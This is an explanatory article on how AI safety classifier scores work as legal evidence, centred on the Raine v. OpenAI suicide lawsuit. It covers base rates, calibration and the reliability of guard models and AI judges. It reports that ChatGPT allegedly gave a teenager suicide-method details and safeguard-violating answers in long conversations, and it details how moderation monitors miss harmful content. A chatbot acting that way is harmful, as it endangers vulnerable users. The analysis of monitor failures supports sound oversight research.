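# Safety classifier scores as evidence in legal and regulatory disputes

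## What is a safety classifier score, and what can it be used to prove?

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that reads a message, an image, a conversation or a whole account and estimates whether it falls in a harmful category, such as self-harm or planned violence. It outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1. Chatbot companies use these scores to pick out the few messages that may need attention, because no staff could read them all. The scores have since been used as evidence. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and that August his parents sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Their complaint, summarised in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), cites moderation scores for his messages and photographs. What a court can conclude from a score depends on how it was produced.

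### From message to action

Suppose a user writes that nobody will have to worry about him after Friday. A safety classifier scores the message separately in each category it covers. OpenAI offers developers a free classifier of this kind, and its guide, *Moderation*, lists thirteen categories. Three concern self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, content in which a speaker expresses an intent to do it, and instructions for it. In this invented example, the message scores 0.62 for self-harm intent and close to zero in every other category.

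These categories describe content. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence. That score is correct even though nobody is in danger, because the category covers anything that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". Even the self-harm intent category concerns what a speaker expresses, and people express such intent in jokes and drafts of novels.

Next, the system compares the score with a threshold and records a flag if the score is high enough. It would flag the Tuesday message at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, even though the score is the same. Real thresholds need not be 0.5, and they probably differ between categories or versions. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one user reported an image flagged for violence at only 0.35, whereas the war-film frame scored 0.38 for graphic violence and was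 not flagged in that category.

A flag reflects the operator's policy as well as the message. A business that builds on someone else's classifier, for example, can add its own cut-off. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a guide for developers, has sample code that first acts on OpenAI's flag and then separately checks the violence score against 0.5. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) present a classifier that rates severity from 0 to 100 and propose thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose moderation. A message that scores 50 is flagged under the strict and moderate policies but not under the loose one.

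After a classifier flags a conversation, a person may review it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this stage for ChatGPT but gives no scores or thresholds. Classifiers and other automated tools flag a conversation or an account, and trained reviewers then assess it in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for deeper investigation. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

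OpenAI has handled self-harm differently. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. Instead, it trains ChatGPT to direct the user to a crisis line. By April 2026 it also had a system for alerting parents who had linked their accounts to a teenager's, in rare cases where the software and human reviewers detected possible acute distress. So the Tuesday message might lead to a hotline number in the reply, an email to a parent, or nothing.

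Scoring, flagging and human review can each leave a record, and these records prove different things. A logged score shows what the model computed, and a flag shows that the score met a criterion someone had set. Only a reviewer's note shows that a person read the message.

### Errors, base rates and calibration

A false positive is a flag on something harmless. According to a thread title on OpenAI's developer forum, the word "elimination" in a mathematics query was flagged for self-harm and violence. A false negative is a failure to flag something harmful. OpenAI admitted in its August 2025 post that some content had got past its blocks, usually because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing".

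How much one flag means depends on how often the classifier makes each mistake, and also on the base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful in the first place. Take 1,000 invented messages, of which 10 express a real intent to self-harm, and a threshold of 0.5:

| | Real intent | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 940 | 942 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

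The classifier misses 2 of the 10 real cases, a false negative rate of 20%. It wrongly flags 50 of the 990 harmless messages, a false positive rate of about 5%. Despite this low false positive rate, only 8 of the 58 flags are right, or about 14%, because harmless messages are so much more common. A higher threshold would reduce false positives but increase false negatives. At 0.8, the same classifier might flag 5 real cases and 10 harmless messages, so a third of its flags would be right, but it would miss half the people in danger.

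An overall accuracy figure is close to worthless as evidence without the base rate and the two error rates. The classifier in the table classifies 948 of 1,000 messages correctly, but a useless one that never flagged anything would classify 990 correctly.

Calibration, a separate property, means that scores match frequencies, so that about 70% of the items scored 0.7 are in fact harmful. The invented classifier is poorly calibrated. All 58 flagged messages scored at least 0.5, so calibrated scores would imply at least 29 real cases among them, but there are only 8. The classifier may still be useful, since it ranks most of the real cases towards the top, but a lawyer would be wrong to read its score of 0.62 as "62% likely".

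Descriptions of OpenAI's moderation scores conflict on whether they are calibrated. The company's current guide calls the score the model's "confidence" that the content belongs in the category. A post on the DeepLearning.AI forum, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, reproduces a definition warning that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". A guide from Mozilla.ai, *OpenAI Moderation*, calls the scores of OpenAI's newer model calibrated. The word "calibrated" also has more than one meaning. Ding and colleagues use it to mean that their score tracks severity, so an 80 from their classifier denotes very bad content rather than an 80% probability.

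Anyone who offers a score as a probability should produce a test on messages like the disputed one, using the same version of the model that scored it. The version matters because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its developer service and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

OpenAI's published performance figures do not show the error rates at the threshold a company actually used. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each text category, such as 0.826 for self-harm intent, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.950 for sexual content. Precision is the share of flags that are right (8 of 58 in the table), and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches (8 of 10). The curve plots one against the other at every possible threshold, and a perfect classifier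 scores 1. Because the area covers all thresholds, the error rates at any one of them cannot be calculated from it. OpenAI also ran these tests in September 2024 on public datasets, which may differ greatly from months of one teenager's private conversations.

### Admissibility, weight and the standard of proof

Evidence is admissible if the court will consider it at all. Its weight, or probative weight, is how strongly it supports or undermines a disputed fact. In an American jury trial, the judge rules on admissibility and the jury decides weight. For example, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Standard Closing Jury Instructions Civil* (2024) leave it to jurors to decide "how much weight to give to any evidence".

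Evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a disputed fact more or less probable, and relevant evidence is admissible unless a specific rule excludes it. The flag on the Tuesday message easily meets this standard because it raises the probability of real intent from the 1% base rate to about 14%, using Bayes' rule, the general formula for such updates. Without other evidence, the claim of real intent is still probably false.

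Expert evidence faces a further test, which varies by court:

- *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, makes federal judges gatekeepers who assess whether an expert's method is scientifically valid, as PolicyRisk summarises it.
- *Frye*, a 1923 federal appeals decision that some states still follow, lets in a scientific method only if specialists in the field generally accept it.

Under the current federal rule, the side offering an expert must prove that the testimony qualifies, as Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026) stress in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*. It is unsettled whether machine output offered without an expert should face the same test. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) describes three years of work on whether the existing federal rules can handle AI-generated evidence.

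The standard of proof is how sure the jury must be at the end of the trial. In most civil cases, including suits for damages, a claim succeeds if it is "more probably true than not true". That wording comes from the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, and people often describe it as a probability above 50%. Criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which courts don't express as a percentage. The Ninth Circuit's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt* lets judges tell jurors that they must be "firmly convinced" of guilt.

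Both standards apply to the evidence as a whole. A score does not have to raise the probability of a claim above 50% by itself, because the jury will weigh it together with the chat logs, the medical history and the witness testimony.

### Three uses of one flag

Evidence can be admissible for one purpose but not for another. In that case, if a party asks in time, Federal Rule of Evidence 105, reproduced in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), requires the judge to restrict the evidence to its proper scope and instruct the jury accordingly. State courts have similar rules, such as the Massachusetts Court System's *Section 105. Limiting evidence that is not admissible against other parties* (2025).

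A party may offer a safety score to prove any of at least three things: that the user was in danger, that the company had notice of the danger (information it received or should have heeded), or that the detector was good or bad. Suppose the detector flagged the Tuesday message, nobody at the company opened the flag, the user harmed himself that Friday, and his family is now suing.

The flag is weak proof that he was in danger on the Tuesday, because about one in seven of this classifier's flags is right. The jury can also read the message and hear a psychiatrist explain it, and after that the score of 0.62 adds very little. A score would matter more if the text had been deleted, or if it were used to show a trend across thousands of messages, more than any juror could read.

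The same flag is much stronger as proof of notice. Its accuracy matters less here than the fact that the company's system made a record about this user at a known time, and whether anyone received that record. If one flag in seven points to a person who may be about to die, there is a fair argument that someone should review the flags, even if the detector is poor. The flag would have given the same notice even if the user had turned out to be safe. This argument has a limit, because a classifier that flagged half of all traffic would give its operator almost no information about any one person.

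The flag is very weak evidence that the classifier was good, because it could have come from a classifier that catches 8 in 10 real cases or from one that catches 3 in 10. To judge the classifier, a court needs the whole table of results, which comes from validation, meaning tests on cases with known answers under conditions like those of real use. A single glaring miss is somewhat stronger evidence than a single hit, because it proves that the classifier can fail on that kind of input, though not how often it does.

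One filing can use scores in all three ways. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* treats the flags on Adam's messages as a record of his decline and as proof that OpenAI's systems were tracking it. It then cites the score of zero for his last photograph, which showed a noose, as a failure of detection. These claims can be consistent, since a classifier can do well on text and badly on images. But the more a family proves that a detector was unreliable, the less its scores prove about danger, though this weakens the argument that the company had notice the least.

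### Who cites scores

Injured users and their families are the most visible group. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits against OpenAI, though they may not all depend on classifier scores.

Defendant companies also have an interest in these logs, because a low score or a missing flag supports the argument that they had no warning. OpenAI made that argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, telling a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Raine case, OpenAI responded with a different count from the records, saying that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). As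 reported, neither argument relies on a score, but both give the other side a reason to ask for the flags.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, accusing it of, among other things, misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Press accounts of the suits do not mention scores. But if a state alleges that a company overstated its product's safety, the quality of the company's detectors is a natural subject of dispute, and their error rates matter far more to that dispute than any one user's flag.

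The last group is people accused because of a score. A flag can start a process that ends in a closed account or a police visit. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) allows users to appeal a sanction but states only that the company "may" notify them of its reasons. When a score is used against someone, it serves as evidence of danger, and the invented flag was weak evidence of that. If a prosecution follows, the jury must be firmly convinced of guilt, and a flag that is right one time in seven falls far short of that standard without other evidence.

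## What do the scores cited in the ChatGPT suicide lawsuits show?

Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025, four and a half months after their son's death. Their law firm set out the classifier evidence in paragraphs 69 to 78 of Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025), which contain these figures:

- OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%.
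- Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- OpenAI's Moderation API, its classifier service for developers, can detect self-harm content "with up to 99.8% accuracy".
- Adam's last photograph, which showed a noose, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

These are all allegations. The parents claim personal knowledge only of their own acts and experiences, and they plead everything else, including how OpenAI's systems work, "upon information and belief".

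### Logged at the time, or scored afterwards?

The lawyers wrote that OpenAI's software scored every message and image in real time, and that their analysis covers "what OpenAI's own systems recorded". If so, OpenAI should have a dated log containing 377 flags.

Several details suggest instead that the chats were re-scored later, which is my best reading of the evidence, although the complaint leaves the question open. The parents found the conversations by searching Adam's devices after he died. They cited the scores in their first filing, before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, so they had the chats but probably not OpenAI's internal logs. They also attribute the score of zero to the "Moderation API", which anyone with the chats could have used to score them, though ChatGPT may or may not run the same model internally. Other figures in the same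 passage, such as 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, look like the results of a text search.

Whether a score was logged at the time or computed later matters most for notice. A logged score would prove that OpenAI held a record about the user on a known date, although whether an automated record amounts to knowledge is a separate legal question. A score computed later proves only that OpenAI could have made such a record with a tool it already gave other companies for free. That would still help the family argue that a safer design was available.

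Re-scoring can be reliable if it uses the same model. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), researchers ran three classifiers five times on each of 258 conversations. Few results changed between runs, and usually only in a secondary category. The choice of classifier mattered far more. OpenAI's flagged 2% of the annotated material, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, mostly because it treats specialised advice as unsafe.

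OpenAI released its current moderation model in September 2024, the month Adam began using ChatGPT regularly, and was still documenting that version in June 2026. A re-scoring in the summer of 2025 may well have used the public model that existed during the chats. A re-scoring for a trial years later might use a different one, since OpenAI plans to upgrade the model continuously. A message can also score differently depending on whether the preceding conversation is included.

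Both sides could clear up most of this uncertainty. OpenAI could produce its logs, with dates, model versions and the exact text scored, or state that it kept none. The family could disclose who ran the analysis and how.

### What the 377 flags count

Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 scored 50% or less, so the cut-off for flagging was below 0.5. It may have come from OpenAI's built-in flags. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), a set of safety tests for language models, reports that an earlier version of the service had a different flag threshold for each category. But an analyst working for the family could also have chosen the cut-off, and a different choice would have changed the total.

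A message that scores below 50% can still be serious. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) compares the current model's self-harm scores with the clinical severity of the text. Messages expressing suicidal thoughts had a median score near 0.35, and scores for suicidal behaviour and attempts converged near 0.70. On that scale, many of the 196 lower-scoring messages could be typical of a person thinking about suicide, and a very high score would not distinguish an attempt from less severe behaviour. The researchers set these cut points by eye from a chart, so they are rough.

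Whether the percentages are probabilities depends on the model that produced them. The warning against reading them that way comes from OpenAI's older documentation. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced "calibrated scores" that better represent the probability of a policy violation. If the scores in the complaint were perfectly calibrated, between about 100 and 263 of the 377 messages would contain self-harm content. (The lower figure assumes every score is at the bottom of its band, and the higher one assumes every score is at the top.) Even then, the scores would give the probability that a message contained self-harm content, not the probability that Adam would harm himself.

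An outside test of OpenAI's model found many missed messages and many false flags. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), a paper by the makers of a competing filter, tested the model on 1,800 messages. The model caught 92 of the 131 messages labelled as self-harm (70%), but only 24% of the messages it flagged had that label. The 24% figure is too low because the test labels suicide separately, while OpenAI's self-harm category includes it. Counting both labels, up to 47% of the flags were correct. The share of correct flags was probably higher in Adam's chats, where real distress was much more common than in ordinary traffic.

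The complaint also does not identify who wrote the flagged messages. OpenAI warns developers that a refusal or other safety-aware reply can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Some of the 377 could therefore be ChatGPT's replies, including ones that recommended a crisis line. Without knowing who wrote a flagged message, readers can't tell whether the flag documents Adam's distress or the product's behavior.

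### The rise in flags

Adam's flags rose roughly eightfold, from two or three a week to more than 20, but he was also using ChatGPT far more. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, he went from "a few dozen chats per day" in January to more than 300 by April. If a few dozen means 36 and a chat means one message, his use also rose about eightfold, and the share of messages flagged stayed near 1%.

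This estimate is crude, since the flag count starts in December and the chat count in January. The danger may still have grown, because a teenager who writes about suicide 20 times a week gives more cause for concern than one who does so twice, regardless of how many other messages he sends. But the rise in flags does not by itself show that the typical message was getting darker. Monthly scores might, but the complaint gives only the totals above 50% and 90%.

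The totals also do not fit a steady climb to just over 20 flags a week. At two or three a week, December would account for about 11 of the 377 flags. The other 366 would average about 25 a week from January 1 to April 11, and flags from before December would lower that average only slightly. So the weekly count either passed 20 well before April or went far above it that month, and a week-by-week table would show which.

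### The 99.8% accuracy claim

The lawyers attribute this figure to "OpenAI's own documentation" but name no document. It does not appear in OpenAI's current moderation guide, its 2024 announcement or its June 2026 information sheet. A press report from the day of the filing, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (2025), attributes it only to the lawsuit. The lawyers may have used an older page or one that has since been revised, but the figure has no known source until they produce that page.

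The information sheet reports a different measure, an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.841 for self-harm. In the competing filter-maker's test, the model's accuracy on self-harm was 82%. The words "up to" suggest that 99.8% was the best of several results. Even a model that is 99.8% accurate can miss many harmful messages when nearly all messages are harmless.

Elsewhere in the complaint, the family makes a good argument against headline figures of this kind. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% in the self-harm instructions category when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but 73.5% in longer conversations. Those scores measure the chatbot's behaviour rather than the moderation classifier's, but a court equally needs to know what the test behind the 99.8% figure contained.

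### The photograph that scored zero

The family can argue that a detector is defective if it gives a photograph of a noose a risk score of zero. OpenAI can reply that, because of that score, it received no alert from the photograph. Both arguments are weaker if the score came from a later re-scoring, because nobody has shown what ChatGPT's own systems computed that night.

The raw output would help establish whether the zero is genuine. OpenAI's service returns zero for an image in any category that handles only text, but its self-harm categories accept images. The output lists the input types each category's score applies to, so it should show whether the model assessed the photograph. The "0%" could also be a small number that someone rounded down.

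A very low score might be correct under OpenAI's definitions. The general self-harm category covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", and a photograph of an empty noose depicts an object rather than an act. In that case the fault would lie in what OpenAI chose to detect. Adam also sent the photograph with a question about it. The model can score an image alone or with text, and anyone who re-scored the image alone would have left out words that made its meaning clearer.

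Misses of this kind seem to be common. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested moderation systems on AI-generated images that people had labelled. The systems were usually right when they flagged an image, but they missed a substantial amount of harmful content. The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that an image was safe. The comparison with Adam's photograph is loose, because the finding covers several kinds of harm, and the harmful images from self-harm prompts mostly showed graphic violence.

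The chat log is better evidence than the classifier score of what the product recognised. ChatGPT replied to the photograph by describing the knot as a variation of a noose, so OpenAI would struggle to use the classifier's score of zero to argue that its product had not recognised the noose. The complaint does not clearly separate the chatbot from the classifier. Its lawyers wrote that "the system" had correctly identified strangulation injuries in Adam's earlier photographs. The chatbot probably identified them, because the Moderation API only scores broad categories, such as violence, and does not identify the cause of an injury.

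### What another analysis "would have revealed"

In paragraph 72, the lawyers turn from individual messages to whole conversations. They allege that OpenAI's technology could find patterns across entire sessions, and that applying it to Adam's chats "would have revealed textbook warning signs", such as isolation and practice attempts. The paragraph reports no score from such an analysis and does not allege that OpenAI ran one.

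The claim may well be true, since reading months of these messages together reveals more than scoring each one separately. But an analyst who knows that Adam died by suicide will also find warning signs easily. A fair test would fix the method in advance and apply it to Adam's chats mixed with those of other heavy users, including distressed people who came to no harm and novelists writing about suicide. The number of other users the method flagged would matter as much as whether it flagged Adam. A good result would support the argument that OpenAI should have used such a system, but it would not prove what the company knew in April 2025.

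### OpenAI's count

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Insurance Journal, it said he had told the chatbot that he had "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm", including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, counting referrals to "crisis resources and trusted individuals". Its other defences include its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm, and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from some claims over content that others provide.

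The count of 100 needs the same scrutiny as the count of 377. Press accounts do not explain who made it or what qualified as a direction to seek help. It might include both crisis line numbers and passing suggestions to talk to a friend. The public cannot check the count because OpenAI filed the fuller chats under seal, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*.

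The total also needs to be compared with the length of the period and the number of times ChatGPT mentioned suicide. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* gives the period as roughly nine months, whereas the complaint covers about seven, from September 2024. If ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, as the family alleges, 100 directions to seek help amount to about one for every 13 mentions. Their timing matters too, because OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline at first but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. The referrals would be a much weaker defence if they were concentrated in the winter than if they were spread through to April. The family also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to replies that contained detailed information about methods, and those replies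 would be counted as successes in a simple total.

OpenAI's figures can also support either side. If ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, it was responding to signs of distress each time. The evidence of his earlier suicidal thoughts supports OpenAI on causation, but OpenAI says he told ChatGPT about them.

### The amended complaint and the coordinated cases

The family amended its complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on suicide conversations twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep users engaged. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amendment, describes this as a change in legal theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The paragraphs on scores are now numbered 73 to 82, but they give the same figures and still do not explain where the scores came from.

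The case is now one of twelve lawsuits against OpenAI coordinated as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431, which puts related cases from different counties before one judge. Judge Stephen Murphy approved the coordination in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3. OpenAI supported it and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases until a coordination judge took over and barred discovery motions in the meantime, though the parties still had to discuss existing discovery disputes in good faith.

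By late July, a judge had begun planning the litigation, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). On December 1, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33.

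Classifier scores may matter less in some of these cases. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Those words alone would be unlikely to trigger a self-harm flag, so the absence of flags would be weak evidence of whether such conversations did harm.

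As of early December 2026, no court appears to have publicly ruled on whether OpenAI must hand over its moderation logs. One judge now manages the shared pretrial work for the coordinated cases, so a single decision on those logs could affect all of them.

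## How far should a score move a judge or jury?

If a judge orders OpenAI to produce its moderation logs, a jury may see a classifier's scores, with their dates, for a user who later died. The jurors will already have some view, from the messages, medical records and family's testimony, of how likely it is that the user was in danger. Bayes' rule shows how much a score should change that view, provided someone has measured how often the classifier errs.

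### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a flag, it is the share of at-risk users the detector flags (its sensitivity) divided by the share of all other users it flags (its false positive rate). Specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate.

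A hypothetical detector scans each user's conversations for a week, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In this example, 0.15% of users are at risk.

- The prior odds are 0.15 to 99.85, or about 0.0015.
- The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, which is 90.
- The posterior odds are about 0.135, which is a probability of about 12%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Among a million users, 1,500 are at risk and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. So 1,350 of its 11,335 flags are correct.

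Improving the classifier's specificity would help far more than improving its sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would raise the probability only from 12% to 13%, whereas a specificity of 99.9% would raise the likelihood ratio to 900 and the probability to about 57%. Rounding also matters, because an expert who testifies to a specificity of "about 99%" could mean 98.5%, which gives a probability of 8%, or 99.4%, which gives 18%.

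Overall accuracy is even less informative here than it was for the 1,000 invented messages. At this base rate, a detector that never flags anyone is 99.85% accurate, which is higher than both the 98.99% of the detector in the example and the 99.8% claimed in the Raine complaint.

The 0.15% is the right starting point for a stranger picked at random from a week's users, but a jury usually knows much more than that. The same flag has a very different effect on a jury that already has other reasons to think the user was in danger:

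| Probability before the flag | After a flag with ratio 9 | After a flag with ratio 90 | After a flag with ratio 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1.3% | 12% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

A company that relies on the absence of a flag can use the same formula. This detector misses 10% of at-risk users and correctly leaves over 99% of other users unflagged, so the likelihood ratio for a missing flag is about 0.1. That would lower a juror's estimate that the user was at risk from 50% to 9%. If the detector caught only half of at-risk users, a missing flag would lower the estimate only to 34%.

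A score carries more information than the flag it triggers. In the invented table of 1,000 messages earlier, 8 of the 58 flagged messages were real, or 14%. Of the 15 that scored above 0.8, 5 were real, compared with only 3 of the 43 that scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The Tuesday message scored 0.62, so its chance of being real is about 7%, half the rate for all flagged messages.

### Where the base rate comes from

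OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that around 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

These figures also depend on a detector, so they are an awkward starting point for judging one. The hypothetical detector above would flag 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share, so anyone estimating the base rate from flags has to correct for false positives. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease, and warned that its estimates might change materially. The post gives no error rates for the measurement.

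The estimate also counts what people write, so the 12% is the chance that a flagged user really expressed planning or intent. The chance of a suicide attempt is probably much lower.

Someone also has to decide which flags were right before a sensitivity or specificity can be calculated. In the same work, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether a reply was desirable, so the result only hints at how often they would agree on the harder question of whether a user was at risk. But if clinicians disagree about users anywhere near as often, their labels could not establish a specificity of 99.9%, because the disagreements would far outnumber errors that occur once in a thousand cases.

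### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90%

Some scores have an assumed base rate built into them. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model, which is a classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The model measures how well a text fits the label "unsafe" and how well it fits the label "safe", and the ratio of the two is the model's estimate of the likelihood ratio. The paper converts this ratio to a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If only 0.15% of texts are unsafe, the same ratio gives a 1.3% probability that the text is unsafe.

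This is easy to correct if the developer discloses the assumption. Many models are also too confident, which is harder to correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. A tester sorts the model's decisions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct decisions, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of decisions in its bin. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. Suppose a model makes 60 decisions at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and 40 decisions at 60% confidence and gets 26 right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.11.

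In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran moderation models on the same 1,400 or so items, drawn from seven public benchmarks and split roughly evenly between harmful and benign. The pooled calibration error of the five models in the main ranking ranged from 0.127 to 0.368. I calculated the last two columns below from the published error rates.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance a flag is right at a 0.15% base rate |
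|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 4.7 | 0.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 3.4 | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 1.1 | 0.2% |

The models would probably do better on ordinary traffic than the last column suggests, because some of the benign items are meant to provoke false alarms. They are also fairly small general-purpose models, and they don't include OpenAI's moderation model. Still, a flag from Llama-3.1-8B on this test is almost no evidence that an item is harmful, since the model flags nearly everything.

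The model's calibration error was 0.030 on the harmful items and 0.730 on the benign ones. The model gives nearly every item a high probability of being harmful, so it is nearly always right on harmful items and mostly wrong on benign ones. The pooled error was 0.368 because half the test items were harmful. In real traffic almost everything is benign, so if the model behaved the same way there, its error would be close to 0.730. A company could truthfully report 0.030 by testing only on harmful messages, so a calibration figure means little without the proportion of harmful and benign cases in the test.

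A model with a low calibration error isn't necessarily a good detector either. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error in the ranking and missed more than half of the harmful items. Hu also found that rescaling each model's confidence by one fitted number cut the calibration error of the general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The rescaling changed none of their decisions, so they missed just as many harmful items and raised just as many false alarms. An expert who testifies that a company "recalibrated" its classifier may be describing this kind of rescaling.

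Scores from guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can be even less informative. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that one such guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. A score of 1.00 from that guard is its verdict written as a number, and a juror could easily mistake it for near-certainty. With so few scores in between, there is also almost no room to set a stricter threshold. When only 1% of harmless items could be flagged, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. Na's own guard, which gives a score in one step, had a calibration error of 4.3%. Na built the competing guard and tested only one reasoning guard, so other designs may do better.

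### When two AI judges disagree

Experts in these cases may use a general-purpose language model to judge thousands of old messages, because clinicians can't read them all. The result can then depend on which model they choose. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, had two models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, use the same written criteria to judge whether each of 3,534 medical answers by chatbots was unsafely overconfident. The two models agreed on 67% of the answers.

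That is worse than it sounds, because two judges who both call most answers safe will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa here was 0.19. Together with the observed agreement, that implies chance alone would have produced agreement on about 59% of the answers.

OpenAI's model called 1,147 answers unsafe that Anthropic's model called safe, while the reverse happened only 15 times. OpenAI's model was therefore much stricter, and in a lawsuit each side could pick the model that favored its case. Doctors reviewed a sample of the answers without seeing the models' verdicts, and their ratings mostly suggested that OpenAI's model was too strict. In a later sample, it caught all 6 answers that most of the doctors called unsafe, but it correctly passed only 55% of the safe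 ones. That gives its unsafe verdicts a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, although 6 cases are far too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely. Both models were also rating a chatbot's medical answers, and they might agree more often or less often about a user's distress.

The same AI judge can also give different verdicts on the same item. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by Meta researchers, tested nine leading models on safety and other judging tasks, using items chosen because judges were likely to be uncertain. Repeating a question or making a trivial change, such as adding random characters, changed 2% to 9% of verdicts. Arguing with the model changed 25% to 71%, usually away from the correct answer. An expert who re-scores a dead user's chats should therefore disclose every prompt and every run, including those with unhelpful results.

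### Many flags on one user

Likelihood ratios for separate flags can be multiplied only if the classifier's errors on them are independent. If they were, two flags with a ratio of 90 each would have a combined ratio of 8,100, which would raise the probability for a user from 0.15% to 92%. A third flag would raise it to 99.9%, and the 377 flags in the Raine complaint would amount to near certainty.

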